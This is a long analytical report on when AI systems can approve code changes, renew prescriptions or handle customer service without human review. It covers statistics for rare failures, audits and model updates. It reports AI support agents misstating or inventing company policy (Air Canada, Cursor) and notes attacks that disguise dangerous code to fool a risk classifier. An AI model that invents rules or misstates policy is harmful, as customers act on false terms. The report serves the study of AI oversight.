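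Together, these answers make a good case against removing reviewers too widely. AI tools can take over much of the search for small errors. But if teams now leave design discussions until the code is ready, the reviewer may be the first person besides the author to consider the design. Automatic approval would then remove the design discussion too. A poor design can pass every test and run for years without an incident while making each later change slower.

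The argument that review spreads knowledge is weaker for the simple changes RADAR selects, because developers learn little from approving the deletion of an unused function. Half of the developers in the survey said review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed, so some of the benefit may already be gone. Adams and colleagues say their network analysis found the trade-off between efficiency and shared knowledge favourable so far, but they do not present the analysis. They accept that the trade-off could change as RADAR approves more kinds of work.

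### Technical debt in code written by agents

Technical debt is the extra work caused later by shortcuts in code that works today. If agents create more of it than people do, a company that judges automatic approval by reverts and incidents will underestimate the harm.

Liu and colleagues ran automated code checkers before and after each of 302,579 AI-written commits (saved sets of changes) from 6,299 public projects and found 484,366 new issues. About 89% were code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. A typical example is code that catches every possible error and ignores it, which hides failures. Of the issues they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

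The AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed. That difference is a good reason to be stricter about security than about code smells when choosing what AI can approve. The study does not compare these commits with human-written ones, so it cannot show that people would have done better. Liu and colleagues also checked a sample of the reported issues by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms.

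Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They removed working functions from real projects and had agents write them again. The original human code and the agents' replacements passed the same tests. The researchers then gave an agent a further task that built on one version or the other, to see which was easier to extend.

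In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents completed fewer of these later tasks when they built on agent-written code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. They did better in three combinations and equally well in one. Standard measures of code complexity mostly did not explain the results. The clearest signs of trouble were subtle differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which the original tests had not caught.

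This is more worrying for automatic approval than a count of code smells, because approval systems rely heavily on tests. But the models, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer ones may write better code. The researchers also measured how well agents could extend the code, and people might have trouble with different things.

Studies disagree about how long agent-written code lasts. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows that much of the disagreement comes from the methods, by analysing the same 854,139 lines from 215 projects in 88 ways. Code from agents that people supervised, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally stayed unchanged longer than human code. Code from Devin, an agent that works more independently, was changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses across projects. Only three of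 the 22, no more than chance would produce, still showed this after the researchers allowed for similarities among lines from the same project.

So the evidence does not show that agent-written code is generally worse. Code that lasts longer is not necessarily better, though, since engineers may leave it alone because it works well or because nobody understands it.

It is also unclear how much of this debt human reviewers would prevent. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that agents often write new code that duplicates what the project can already do. An engineer who later fixes a bug in the original may miss the copy. Yet human reviewers responded neutrally or positively to these pull requests, so the duplication built up unnoticed. Requiring human approval will not help much if reviewers don't look for duplicates. An automated search might do better.

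### Keeping design review without reading every change

A company can keep some of the benefits of human review without having people read every pull request. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed was trying to persuade coworkers to care more about the design document than the code. A team could have a person approve the design of a new feature and let software review the small changes that carry it out. This would help with the redesign split into ten pull requests, because someone would have seen the whole plan. Developers in the survey also favoured more checking by authors before they ask for a review. Those who used AI to review code found it no easier to keep up with the volume.

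*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to check whether people still understand what their agents build. It also finds that human review comments per line of code have fallen in leading open-source AI projects. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks an important piece of work, and the people responsible explain it without AI assistance. The team as a whole must be able to explain the design and how the code behaves. If it cannot, work on that part stops until it can.

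Bodkin and colleagues designed these audits for companies that build frontier AI, and have not yet shown that the audits prevent failures. An ordinary software company could try a smaller version by choosing a few automatically approved changes each month and asking their authors to explain them to a colleague. A simple change, such as deleting an unused function, should take a minute to explain. If authors regularly struggle to explain larger changes, the company is letting too much code merge without a human reviewer, even if few changes are reverted.

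## How much evidence is enough to remove review?

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, used to require a person to approve every change to its largest code repository. In 2026, it dropped that requirement for changes that a model labels low-risk. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) describe the rollout in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, with enough detail to show how much a company can learn from several hundred changes that caused no failures.

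The repository holds Vercel's marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and dashboards, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. A Gemini model reads each change with its title and description, then labels it high-risk or low-risk. High-risk changes include those affecting authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure. Low-risk changes include styling, tests, documentation and features still switched off. The model must quote lines from the code before it gives a label. Two fixed rules override the model's label. A change to 100 or more files is always high-risk, and a change to a protected part of the repository always needs human review.

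Vercel introduced the system in three phases:

1. The model labelled every change while people reviewed them all as before. This is called *shadow mode*, because the automated decisions have no effect. Vercel spent about three weeks adjusting the prompt until the labels were accurate enough.
2. The model posted its label and reasons on each pull request, and engineers could mark a label as incorrect.
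3. The system approved low-risk changes automatically, though engineers could still ask for a review.

Before starting the experiment, Vercel decided to end it if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%, or if rollbacks (returning the live site to an earlier version) exceeded 7.2 a week, three times the baseline. It would also end the experiment if engineers turned against the system.

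In the third phase, 671 low-risk changes merged without review. Engineers reverted none of them, and none led to a rollback. Another 513 low-risk changes received a review anyway, and engineers reverted two of them (0.39%).

### What zero failures in 671 can support

If every change independently has the same chance *p* of being reverted, the chance of seeing no reverts in *n* changes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the true rate were 1%, Vercel would have had about a 0.1% chance of seeing no reverts in 671 changes, so a rate that high is very unlikely. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance would be 51%, so the result cannot rule that rate out.

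By convention, statisticians rule out rates that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate is the solution to

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, or approximately *p* = 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is a one-sided 95% upper bound, often called the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising it in 1983. For 671 changes, it gives 0.45%. Vercel reports 0.6% because it used a two-sided interval and a slightly different formula. Both figures are below the 1% limit that Vercel had set.

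Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that after ten clean approvals, a failure rate as high as 25.9% is still possible. Ten trials are too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. The 25.9% is an upper bound on the failure rate, not the chance that the eleventh action will fail.

The number of cases needed grows quickly as the acceptable rate falls. The last column assumes 200 unreviewed changes a week.

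| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Time with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1.5 weeks |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 15 weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | almost 3 years |

A single failure therefore raises the number of trials required by more than half. *CORE-RL* (2026) shows the same pattern for a looser standard. Establishing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5% takes 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

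Intercom's pilot of just over 100 changes had no reverts, which by the same arithmetic shows only that the revert rate is below about 3%. Intercom then let 497 changes through in four weeks with no human involvement. That would lower the bound to 0.6% if none had been reverted, but Intercom does not say how many were.

### Comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes

Phamous and colleagues conclude that skipping review "made no measurable difference". But with only two reverts in total, Vercel could have detected only a very large difference. If review had no effect, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about 19% of the time. Vercel would need about 5,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the revert rate from 0.4% to 0.8%.

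A study would also need to assign changes to the reviewed and unreviewed groups at random. At Vercel, engineers chose which low-risk changes to have reviewed. If they asked for reviews when they were unsure, the unreviewed group would have contained easier changes. But some teams just liked reviewing each other's work, and 70% of the voluntary reviews produced no comments, so the groups may not have differed much.

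### Failures too rare to count

Some errors would be so expensive that no realistic record could justify removing review. Suppose a mistake in the login system would cost $10 million, a review costs $50, and the reviewer would always catch the mistake. Review is then worth its cost unless the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 200,000 per change. The company would need about 600,000 changes without a failure to establish that by counting, which would take 29 years at 400 changes a week.

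A clean test also provides little evidence about small differences between rare risks. Kaur's main example is a test of 520 prompts. A model that causes harm 0.1% of the time would pass it cleanly 59% of the time, and a model with half that rate would pass 77% of the time, so a clean result is only slight evidence that a model has the lower rate.

Tests that try to provoke a failure can be much more informative than ordinary tests. Kaur gives a hypothetical attack that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed attack provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts in an ordinary test for a 0.1% harm rate. A company could also disguise dangerous code as a styling change and check whether its classifier flags it. If it does, the company has evidence that the classifier resists the attacks it was tested on, but not every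 attack.

For the most serious actions, a rule based on consequences is more practical than one based on a track record. Taneja and Weber's system sorts agents' actions into 33 classes, and 13 of them, including deployments and access to credentials, always require human review, however good the track record. Vercel does the same with payments and authentication.

Small failure rates add up over many actions, as they do over the steps of a long task. At a rate of 0.5%, Taneja and Weber expect five failures in 1,000 unattended actions. A company that can tolerate only one failure a quarter should work backwards from that limit to the failure rate it needs.

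### Which cases count as evidence

The 3/*n* rule assumes that each case is an independent test, which is often untrue in software. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes an AI reviewer at Rewind, a backup software company. After a week in shadow mode and a week of live use, Rewind had linked no reverts or incidents to the changes the reviewer approved. At forty pull requests a day, with about 40% approved, the live week would have included at most about 110 approvals. Many were one-line updates that moved dozens of services to a new version of a shared library. A fault in the library could make all the updates fail together, so thirty of them may provide little more evidence than one independent test.

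Clustering can also make a system appear to improve when it has not. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, analysed how often test drivers or the software ended autonomous driving on public roads. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly over two years, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. After allowing for this extra variation, the researchers could not distinguish the trend from no change.

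Taneja and Weber, whose company makes software that controls agents' actions, point out that a count of actions approved under human review measures how often things go wrong with a reviewer present. If the reviewer rejected the dangerous proposals, the record is clean partly because of the reviewer. Their system resets its count after every rejection, so a clean run contains only actions that a person approved. This makes the count cautious, but it still does not measure what would happen without the reviewer.

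Shadow mode can help if the company records what the model would have done before anyone corrects it, but the result depends on how carefully people judge those decisions. Rewind required 90% agreement between its AI reviewer and people before going live, and later reported about 99% agreement on changes the AI had approved. However, someone who approves nearly everything would also agree with nearly every approval. Rewind also posted the AI's verdicts during shadow mode, so reviewers could see them before deciding. A better test would hide the verdicts and give experienced engineers enough time to judge a random sample.

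The cases used to tune a system should also be separate from those used to test it. *READY or Not* (2026), which evaluates agents on clinical cases, chooses a confidence threshold on one set of cases, freezes it, and tests it on 375 others. Vercel adjusted its prompt for three weeks to reach its accuracy targets. Phamous and colleagues do not say whether they tested the final prompt on fresh changes, so the reported accuracy may be somewhat too high.

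### When the classifier finds no evidence of risk

Vercel's classifier labels a change low-risk if it finds no evidence of risk in the code. Phamous and colleagues say they tuned it to err toward false alarms, because a needless review does less harm than a dangerous change that nobody reads. The tuning affects how the classifier treats suspicious code, so it doesn't conflict with labeling a change low-risk when the classifier finds nothing suspicious.

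Vercel's classifier may miss evidence of risk outside the change it is reviewing, because it has no tools for looking at the rest of the code. Intercom found an example of this kind of risk when it tested its own reviewer on past changes. A one-line text edit looked harmless, but the new wording contradicted a validation check elsewhere in the program. Intercom's agent caught the problem by tracing how the program runs. Vercel's classifier would probably have found no evidence of risk, because it would have seen only the edited line.

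The classifier also misses some of the risks it is supposed to detect. It labels 8% of security changes and 7% of data-integrity changes as low-risk, though the rule for protected parts of the repository may catch some of these. A safer default would send a change to a person unless there was a positive reason to consider it harmless. Meta's RADAR takes this approach by approving only edits in listed safe categories. People would then have to review more changes that are unusual but harmless.

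An attacker would try to get a dangerous change labelled low-risk, so a successful attack could do more harm than Phamous and colleagues suggest. They say the worst it could do is get one low-risk change approved. Vercel reduces the risk of such an attack by never automatically approving changes from first-time contributors and other untrusted authors.

### When a person approves a flagged change

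During the experiment, one rollback followed an incident. A change to how the site redirects visitors caused the incident. The classifier had labelled the change high-risk, and a person then reviewed, approved and merged it.

One incident cannot show how often the classifier or the reviewers are right. It also cannot show whether removing review from low-risk changes is safe, since this change had a reviewer. It does show that a correct warning is not enough if the person who receives it approves the change anyway.

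Vercel hoped that engineers with fewer changes to read would review the risky ones better, and some signs suggest that they did. Reviews per engineer fell from 13 a week to just over five, and the share of reviews of high-risk changes that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But the share of high-risk changes that people rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%. For changes like the redirect, a second safeguard, such as releasing the change to a small share of visitors first, might work better than another warning.

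### What repeated runs add to average accuracy

Vercel counts each change once, as a success or a failure. Researchers also run an agent several times on the same task, because two agents with the same average accuracy can be very different to supervise.

Suppose a shop has two refund agents that each get 90% of decisions right across 100 types of request. The first always succeeds on 90 types and always fails on the other ten. The second has a 90% chance of success on every type. If each agent handles every type five times, the first gets all five right on 90% of types, while the second does so on only about 59% (0.9^5). The shop could let the first agent handle its 90 good types alone and send the rest to people, but the second agent has no such group to exempt from review.

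*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the share of tasks that succeed on every run as its measure of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from success. If *p* is an agent's success rate on one task, its consistency is

(2*p* − 1)²

averaged over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. In the example, the first refund agent scores 1 and the second 0.64. A high score is therefore useful only alongside accuracy, because an agent can be consistently wrong.

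Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times each on simulated airline customer service and on general research tasks. The models dated from early 2024 to mid-2026. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but consistency remained low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Some models also did noticeably worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. In the airline tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

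The airline results come from only 26 tasks, after the researchers removed 24 with errors. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The method can still help a company decide where to remove review. Running each task five times measures how much an agent's results vary on those 26 tasks, but not how it will do on other tasks, so the runs don't count as 130 independent cases for the 3/*n* rule.

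*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends setting a minimum result for each measure before testing. It also recommends against combining the measures into a single score, because an agent's high consistency could then make up for breaking rules.

### Audits and stopping rules

Once a company removes review, it will overlook errors unless it looks for them in other ways. Reverts and incidents miss some errors and reveal others late, so the company should count a change as clean only after it has been in use long enough for problems to appear.

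Random audits can find errors that nobody has reported. If Vercel merged 200 unreviewed changes a week and an engineer carefully read a random 10% of them, it would take about 15 weeks to reach the 299 clean audits that support a 1% limit. If the engineer noticed only half of all faults, the same result would support a limit of about 2%.

Audit results also become less reliable with age. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that past audits cannot guarantee the current error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change. In Deng's method, a company states that assumption in advance and subtracts the possible increase from its error limit. Suppose the limit is 1%, the company assumes the rate could rise by 0.02 percentage points a week, and the average audit is ten weeks old. The audits must then support a limit of 0.8%, which takes 373 clean cases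 instead of 299.

Deng tested the method on financial transaction records, using simulated audits. Too few audits delayed automation, while too many eventually increased the total workload. In one dataset, software could decide 84.4% of cases if fraud patterns stayed the same, but people still had to check 24.1% of all cases because the audits included some cases the software had decided.

Companies should check audits and outcome data against limits set in advance, as Vercel did. But Vercel's limits were loose. Even 34 reverts among the 671 unreviewed changes would have kept the rate below 5.1%. The 1.7% baseline seems to include risky changes, while reviewed low-risk changes had a revert rate of only 0.39%. If Vercel had expected a rate of about 0.4%, it could have stopped at the seventh revert, because seven or more would occur by chance in 671 changes only about 2% of the time.

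AWS recommends that software automatically restore an agent's previous version when quality falls below a set level, and that companies test this rollback every quarter. When a company switches automation off, people also have to take back the work. At Vercel, returning to the old rule would more than double each engineer's reviews, so a company needs to plan for the extra work before an emergency.

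### Testing again when something changes

A model's error rate can rise, even if the model stays the same, when its mix of work changes. North expects library updates to make up a smaller share of the AI reviewer's work as Rewind extends it to more code. If library updates fail 0.1% of the time and new application code fails 1% of the time, an even mix fails 0.55% of the time. With 90% new code, the rate rises to 0.91%. Measuring the error rate separately for each kind of change would keep a low rate on easy changes from hiding a higher rate on hard ones.

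A new model requires more testing. Pan, Hong and Xie argue that reliability evidence expires when the model, its tools or its reference documents change. AWS puts a model change in the same high-risk tier as an increase in autonomy, and Stark reports that Ona treats a new model as a material change to its approval policy.

An updated model needs retesting even if its average accuracy improves. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise the average while causing errors on cases the old model got right. No single signal, including the new model's confidence, reliably predicted which cases would fail. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found that minor updates could be more stable than major ones, but less so when the prompt made the model follow a rigid series of steps. Companies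 whose automated reviewers work through a fixed checklist may therefore need to retest even after minor updates.

Companies often have little choice about when to switch models. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) reports that providers retire models roughly every 12 months, so few systems will keep one model for the three years that a 0.01% limit could require. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source projects that had to replace a model and found failures with no visible error in 14 of 180 cases. When its model was missing, one app identified every dog as a golden retriever. An approval system with a similar fault could approve every change. Vercel guards against this by sending a change to a person if the classifier fails or returns an invalid answer.

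*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends fixing the model version where possible, rerunning all tests after even a minor update, and keeping a few test cases that reveal changes in behavior. Each case should run several times. In a small test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database code from the same model passed every test one day and failed one the next day. The paper suggests that a hidden change by the provider was the cause, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the result.

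A company that replaces its AI reviewer can reuse some of its old evidence by running both models on the same past changes. Suppose the old model approved 600 of 1,000 changes and the new one approves 620, with 590 approved by both. The old model's record still limits how many of those 590 can be dangerous, so people can concentrate on the 30 changes that only the new model approved. This does not work when the company replaces the agent that writes the code, because the new agent may make mistakes that the reviewer has not encountered and the old record does not include.

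## When may a model decide about a customer or patient alone?

When an agent merges bad code, the company that skipped the review usually bears the loss, and its engineers can often restore the earlier version. But a mistake about a customer or patient may mostly harm someone outside the company. If the shop's agent wrongly refuses a $40 refund, for example, the shop keeps the $40. A confidence threshold based only on the shop's own losses would give that error almost no weight, so the threshold has to account for the customer's losses too.

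The company is also less likely to find out when the model is wrong. A customer who gets a wrong answer may give up, and a patient may not connect a new symptom with a prescription that software renewed three months earlier. Even if the company does find out, it may not be able to undo harm to a patient the way it could restore lost data from a backup.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing whether software can renew prescriptions, a decision that normally requires a licensed clinician. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a limited trial, and it did so for Doctronic, which makes an AI health assistant. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025, and the pilot began in January 2026.

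The agreement lists 192 eligible drugs for common conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression. Doctronic's system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a drug or change a dose. Controlled substances are excluded. Injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring are also excluded, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The monitoring exclusion is loose, since the list includes the diabetes drug metformin even though the memorandum notes that kidney tests are relevant to renewing it.

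A renewal has four stages:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system searches pharmacy dispensing records for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either renews the prescription or hands the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

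The system must escalate if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information, signs of a complication or a case too complex for its guidelines. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. But if the software cannot read the label or match the patient's name, the patient gets only an email address for technical support. Someone who is about to run out of tablets needs a pharmacist or doctor instead.

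"Too complex" also leaves a lot of judgment to the software. A second Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, covers only psychiatric drugs and has more concrete triggers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists suicidality, signs of mania, severe adverse effects, pregnancy and any request for a person. Testers can check whether a system responds to each of these much more easily than they can check how it handles complexity in general.

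### How doctors' review is meant to shrink

Under the original agreement, doctors would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal after the system had issued it. After that, they would check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Review after the fact is more useful here than for an email, because a doctor who finds a mistake the next day can still stop the patient from taking most of a 90-day supply, but it doesn't help if the first few doses cause the harm.

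The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since tightened the first phase. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second phase, and the office must approve the move. Under the old rule, several hundred uneventful renewals of allergy tablets could have allowed heart drugs to move to the second phase.

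A group can still include drugs with very different risks. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, and one contains both aspirin and apixaban, a prescription anticoagulant that can cause serious bleeding. If the new groups follow those classes, 250 renewals that were mostly for aspirin would reveal little about apixaban. Even 250 renewals of one drug with no serious error would show only that the rate of serious errors was probably below 1.2%, by the 3/*n* rule.

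The two pilots also differ in what counts as passing. Legion's system must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure how often its system agrees with doctors but does not set a passing score.

### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports from the state's data sheet that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overcautious. For every 1,000 requests, these percentages work out as follows:

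| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| System escalated | 193 | 87 | 280 |

If the doctors were always right, 258 of these requests needed a doctor's attention, and the system would have renewed 65 of them, a miss rate of about 25%. The 91% agreement rate looks better because most requests were straightforward.

The doctors were not always right, however. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that a second doctor reviewed the renewals the first had questioned, and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. At least one of the two doctors accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. If one doctor's acceptance is enough, the miss rate falls to about 10%. But this method can only raise the agreement rate, because the second doctor saw only the renewals the first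 had questioned. A fairer test would also give the second doctor a sample of those the first had approved. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet the standard Utah set for Legion.

Other reasons for caution are that the sample was small, the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case from information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a new medicine, the reviewer might not know to ask about it. Automation bias could also make doctors agree with the system too readily. According to State of Utah slides, reviewers agreed with the system as often as with one another. That is a sensible comparison, but two doctors reading the same incomplete history can agree and both be wrong. The state has started an independent evaluation.

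About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the disagreements between doctors and the system as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misusing the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

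Doctors were still approving every renewal seven months after the launch, so the results contain no evidence about how patients fare when the system acts alone.

### What doctors object to, and the state's reply

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who renew without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That answers the objection to the first phase but not to the later ones, when the consumer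 group Public Citizen (2026) warns that human review would become occasional.

The American College of Physicians objects that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It adds that agreement rates alone do not show the tool is safe to use independently. As with code review, a system could match a doctor's decision on every renewal and still remove an occasion when the doctor would have asked about something else.

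The state's best reply is a comparison with how renewals already work. Its policy memorandum points out that a Utah pharmacist can give an emergency refill from dispensing records without reaching the prescriber, and that staff at busy clinics often approve renewals with little individual review. Delay is also dangerous, and the memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. In the inequality for when review is worthwhile, doses missed during the delay therefore count against review, along with the doctor's time.

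But the same memorandum acknowledges that the comparison is incomplete. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Doctronic uses a record of what pharmacies dispensed, which does not show kidney function, blood pressure or a diagnosis that the patient forgets to mention. Such information matters most in long-term illness, the pilot's main use. High model confidence would not solve this problem, because it would be based on the same incomplete record.

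The office considered allowing renewals only when Doctronic could obtain the patient's full health record or the patient had accepted a free video appointment. It rejected this rule partly because an estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider, and these adults may benefit most from the service. It recommended instead that Doctronic offer both options and record why a patient declines. This compromise is reasonable for an antihistamine but harder to defend for a drug whose safe dose depends on a recent blood test.

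The office proposed stricter conditions for riskier drugs. Before renewing apixaban or two similar drugs, the system would ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned surgery, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90. The office has also removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the sedative butalbital from the list.

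In October 2026, Utah expanded the programme further by approving three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026). The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

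### Who is liable for a bad renewal

Patients keep every legal remedy they would otherwise have, and Doctronic must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or set aside its own funds. Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. It now reports that its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

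Every renewal also carries the name of a licensed doctor, whom the office describes as an accountable practitioner. But the signed agreement suspends enforcement of several professional conduct rules against a doctor who is involved only as the named prescriber. Once renewals are no longer reviewed before they are issued, that doctor may never see the case, so the name on the label does not mean that anyone checked the prescription. An injured patient may still be able to sue. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, called the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries.

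### When a support agent should hand over

Customer service usually involves smaller harms and far more cases, but companies can set similar limits. For the refund shop, a workable set of rules might be:

- **Permitted topics.** The agent handles orders, deliveries and returns. A customer who reports that the kettle burned them goes to a person, even if all they request is a refund.
- **Refund limits.** The payment system enforces a limit per refund and per customer, and any larger claim goes to staff.
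- **Request.** The customer reaches a person by asking once, without giving a reason.
- **Repeated failure.** After two unsuccessful attempts at the same problem, the agent stops trying.
- **Distress.** Threats of self-harm, a recent death or signs that the customer cannot follow the conversation trigger a handover.

The last rule depends on the model recognising distress, which it will sometimes fail to do. A visible button for reaching a person protects customers whom the model misreads. The employee should receive the conversation so far, so an upset customer doesn't have to repeat it. If nobody is on duty, the shop needs to extend any deadline that would pass in the meantime, such as the last day for returning the kettle.

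Incentives can undermine these rules. Utah's office requires companies to treat escalation as the tool working correctly, and writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. Vendors of commercial support software often do gain when it escalates less. Intercom has charged for its support agent, Fin, by the resolved conversation, and has counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Customers who leave without asking include satisfied ones, but also people who gave up or believed a wrong answer.

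### Klarna's partial return to people

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. It also reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of 11.

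In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting more human agents so that customers could always speak to a person. It kept its AI assistant, which by late 2025 was doing the work of 853 employees by the company's count. The episode is better evidence for letting customers reach a person than for taking routine questions away from the software.

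Klarna's original measures did not predict the problem. An assistant can be fast because it solves problems quickly or because it brushes customers off. Average satisfaction can stay level if the assistant does better on simple questions and worse on disputed payments, where a bad answer does the customer more harm. The fall in repeat enquiries is stronger evidence that the assistant solved problems, since people with unsolved problems often write again. But some of them complain to their bank instead, and a customer who was confidently given a wrong answer has no reason to write again until it causes a problem.

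Random audits of closed conversations, including those marked as resolved, would give a shop a better estimate. Complaints, disputed card payments and decisions that staff later reverse can add cases the audits miss.

### Answers that have the effect of actions

Schemes that sort tool calls by consequence can leave out the agent's replies. A customer may rely on a reply even though it changes no database and moves no money.

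In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. The chatbot answered that customers could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, and the airline refused his claim.

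In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, and that a customer has no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. A link to the correct policy was therefore not an adequate safeguard. The chat would also have counted as resolved by a typical measure, because Moffatt got an answer and bought the tickets.

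Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, had a similar failure in April 2025. A fault was logging out users who switched between computers. When one of them wrote to customer support, a reply signed "Sam" said that a security policy limited each subscription to one device. Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised and corrected the claim. The company then began labelling AI replies to support emails.

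A label warns customers but does not make an answer correct. In both cases, the agent stated a rule that customers would reasonably take as the company's decision. A company can have the agent quote approved policy text and escalate questions that no text covers. It can also treat any statement about what a customer is owed or forbidden to do as an action, so that promising a $900 refund needs the same approval as issuing one. A check that looked only for promises of money might still have missed Cursor's error, because the invented policy restricted customers.

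### Where European law requires a person

European Union law limits where engineers can set the threshold. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Refusing a $40 refund would probably not qualify, but closing an account that someone needs for work might.

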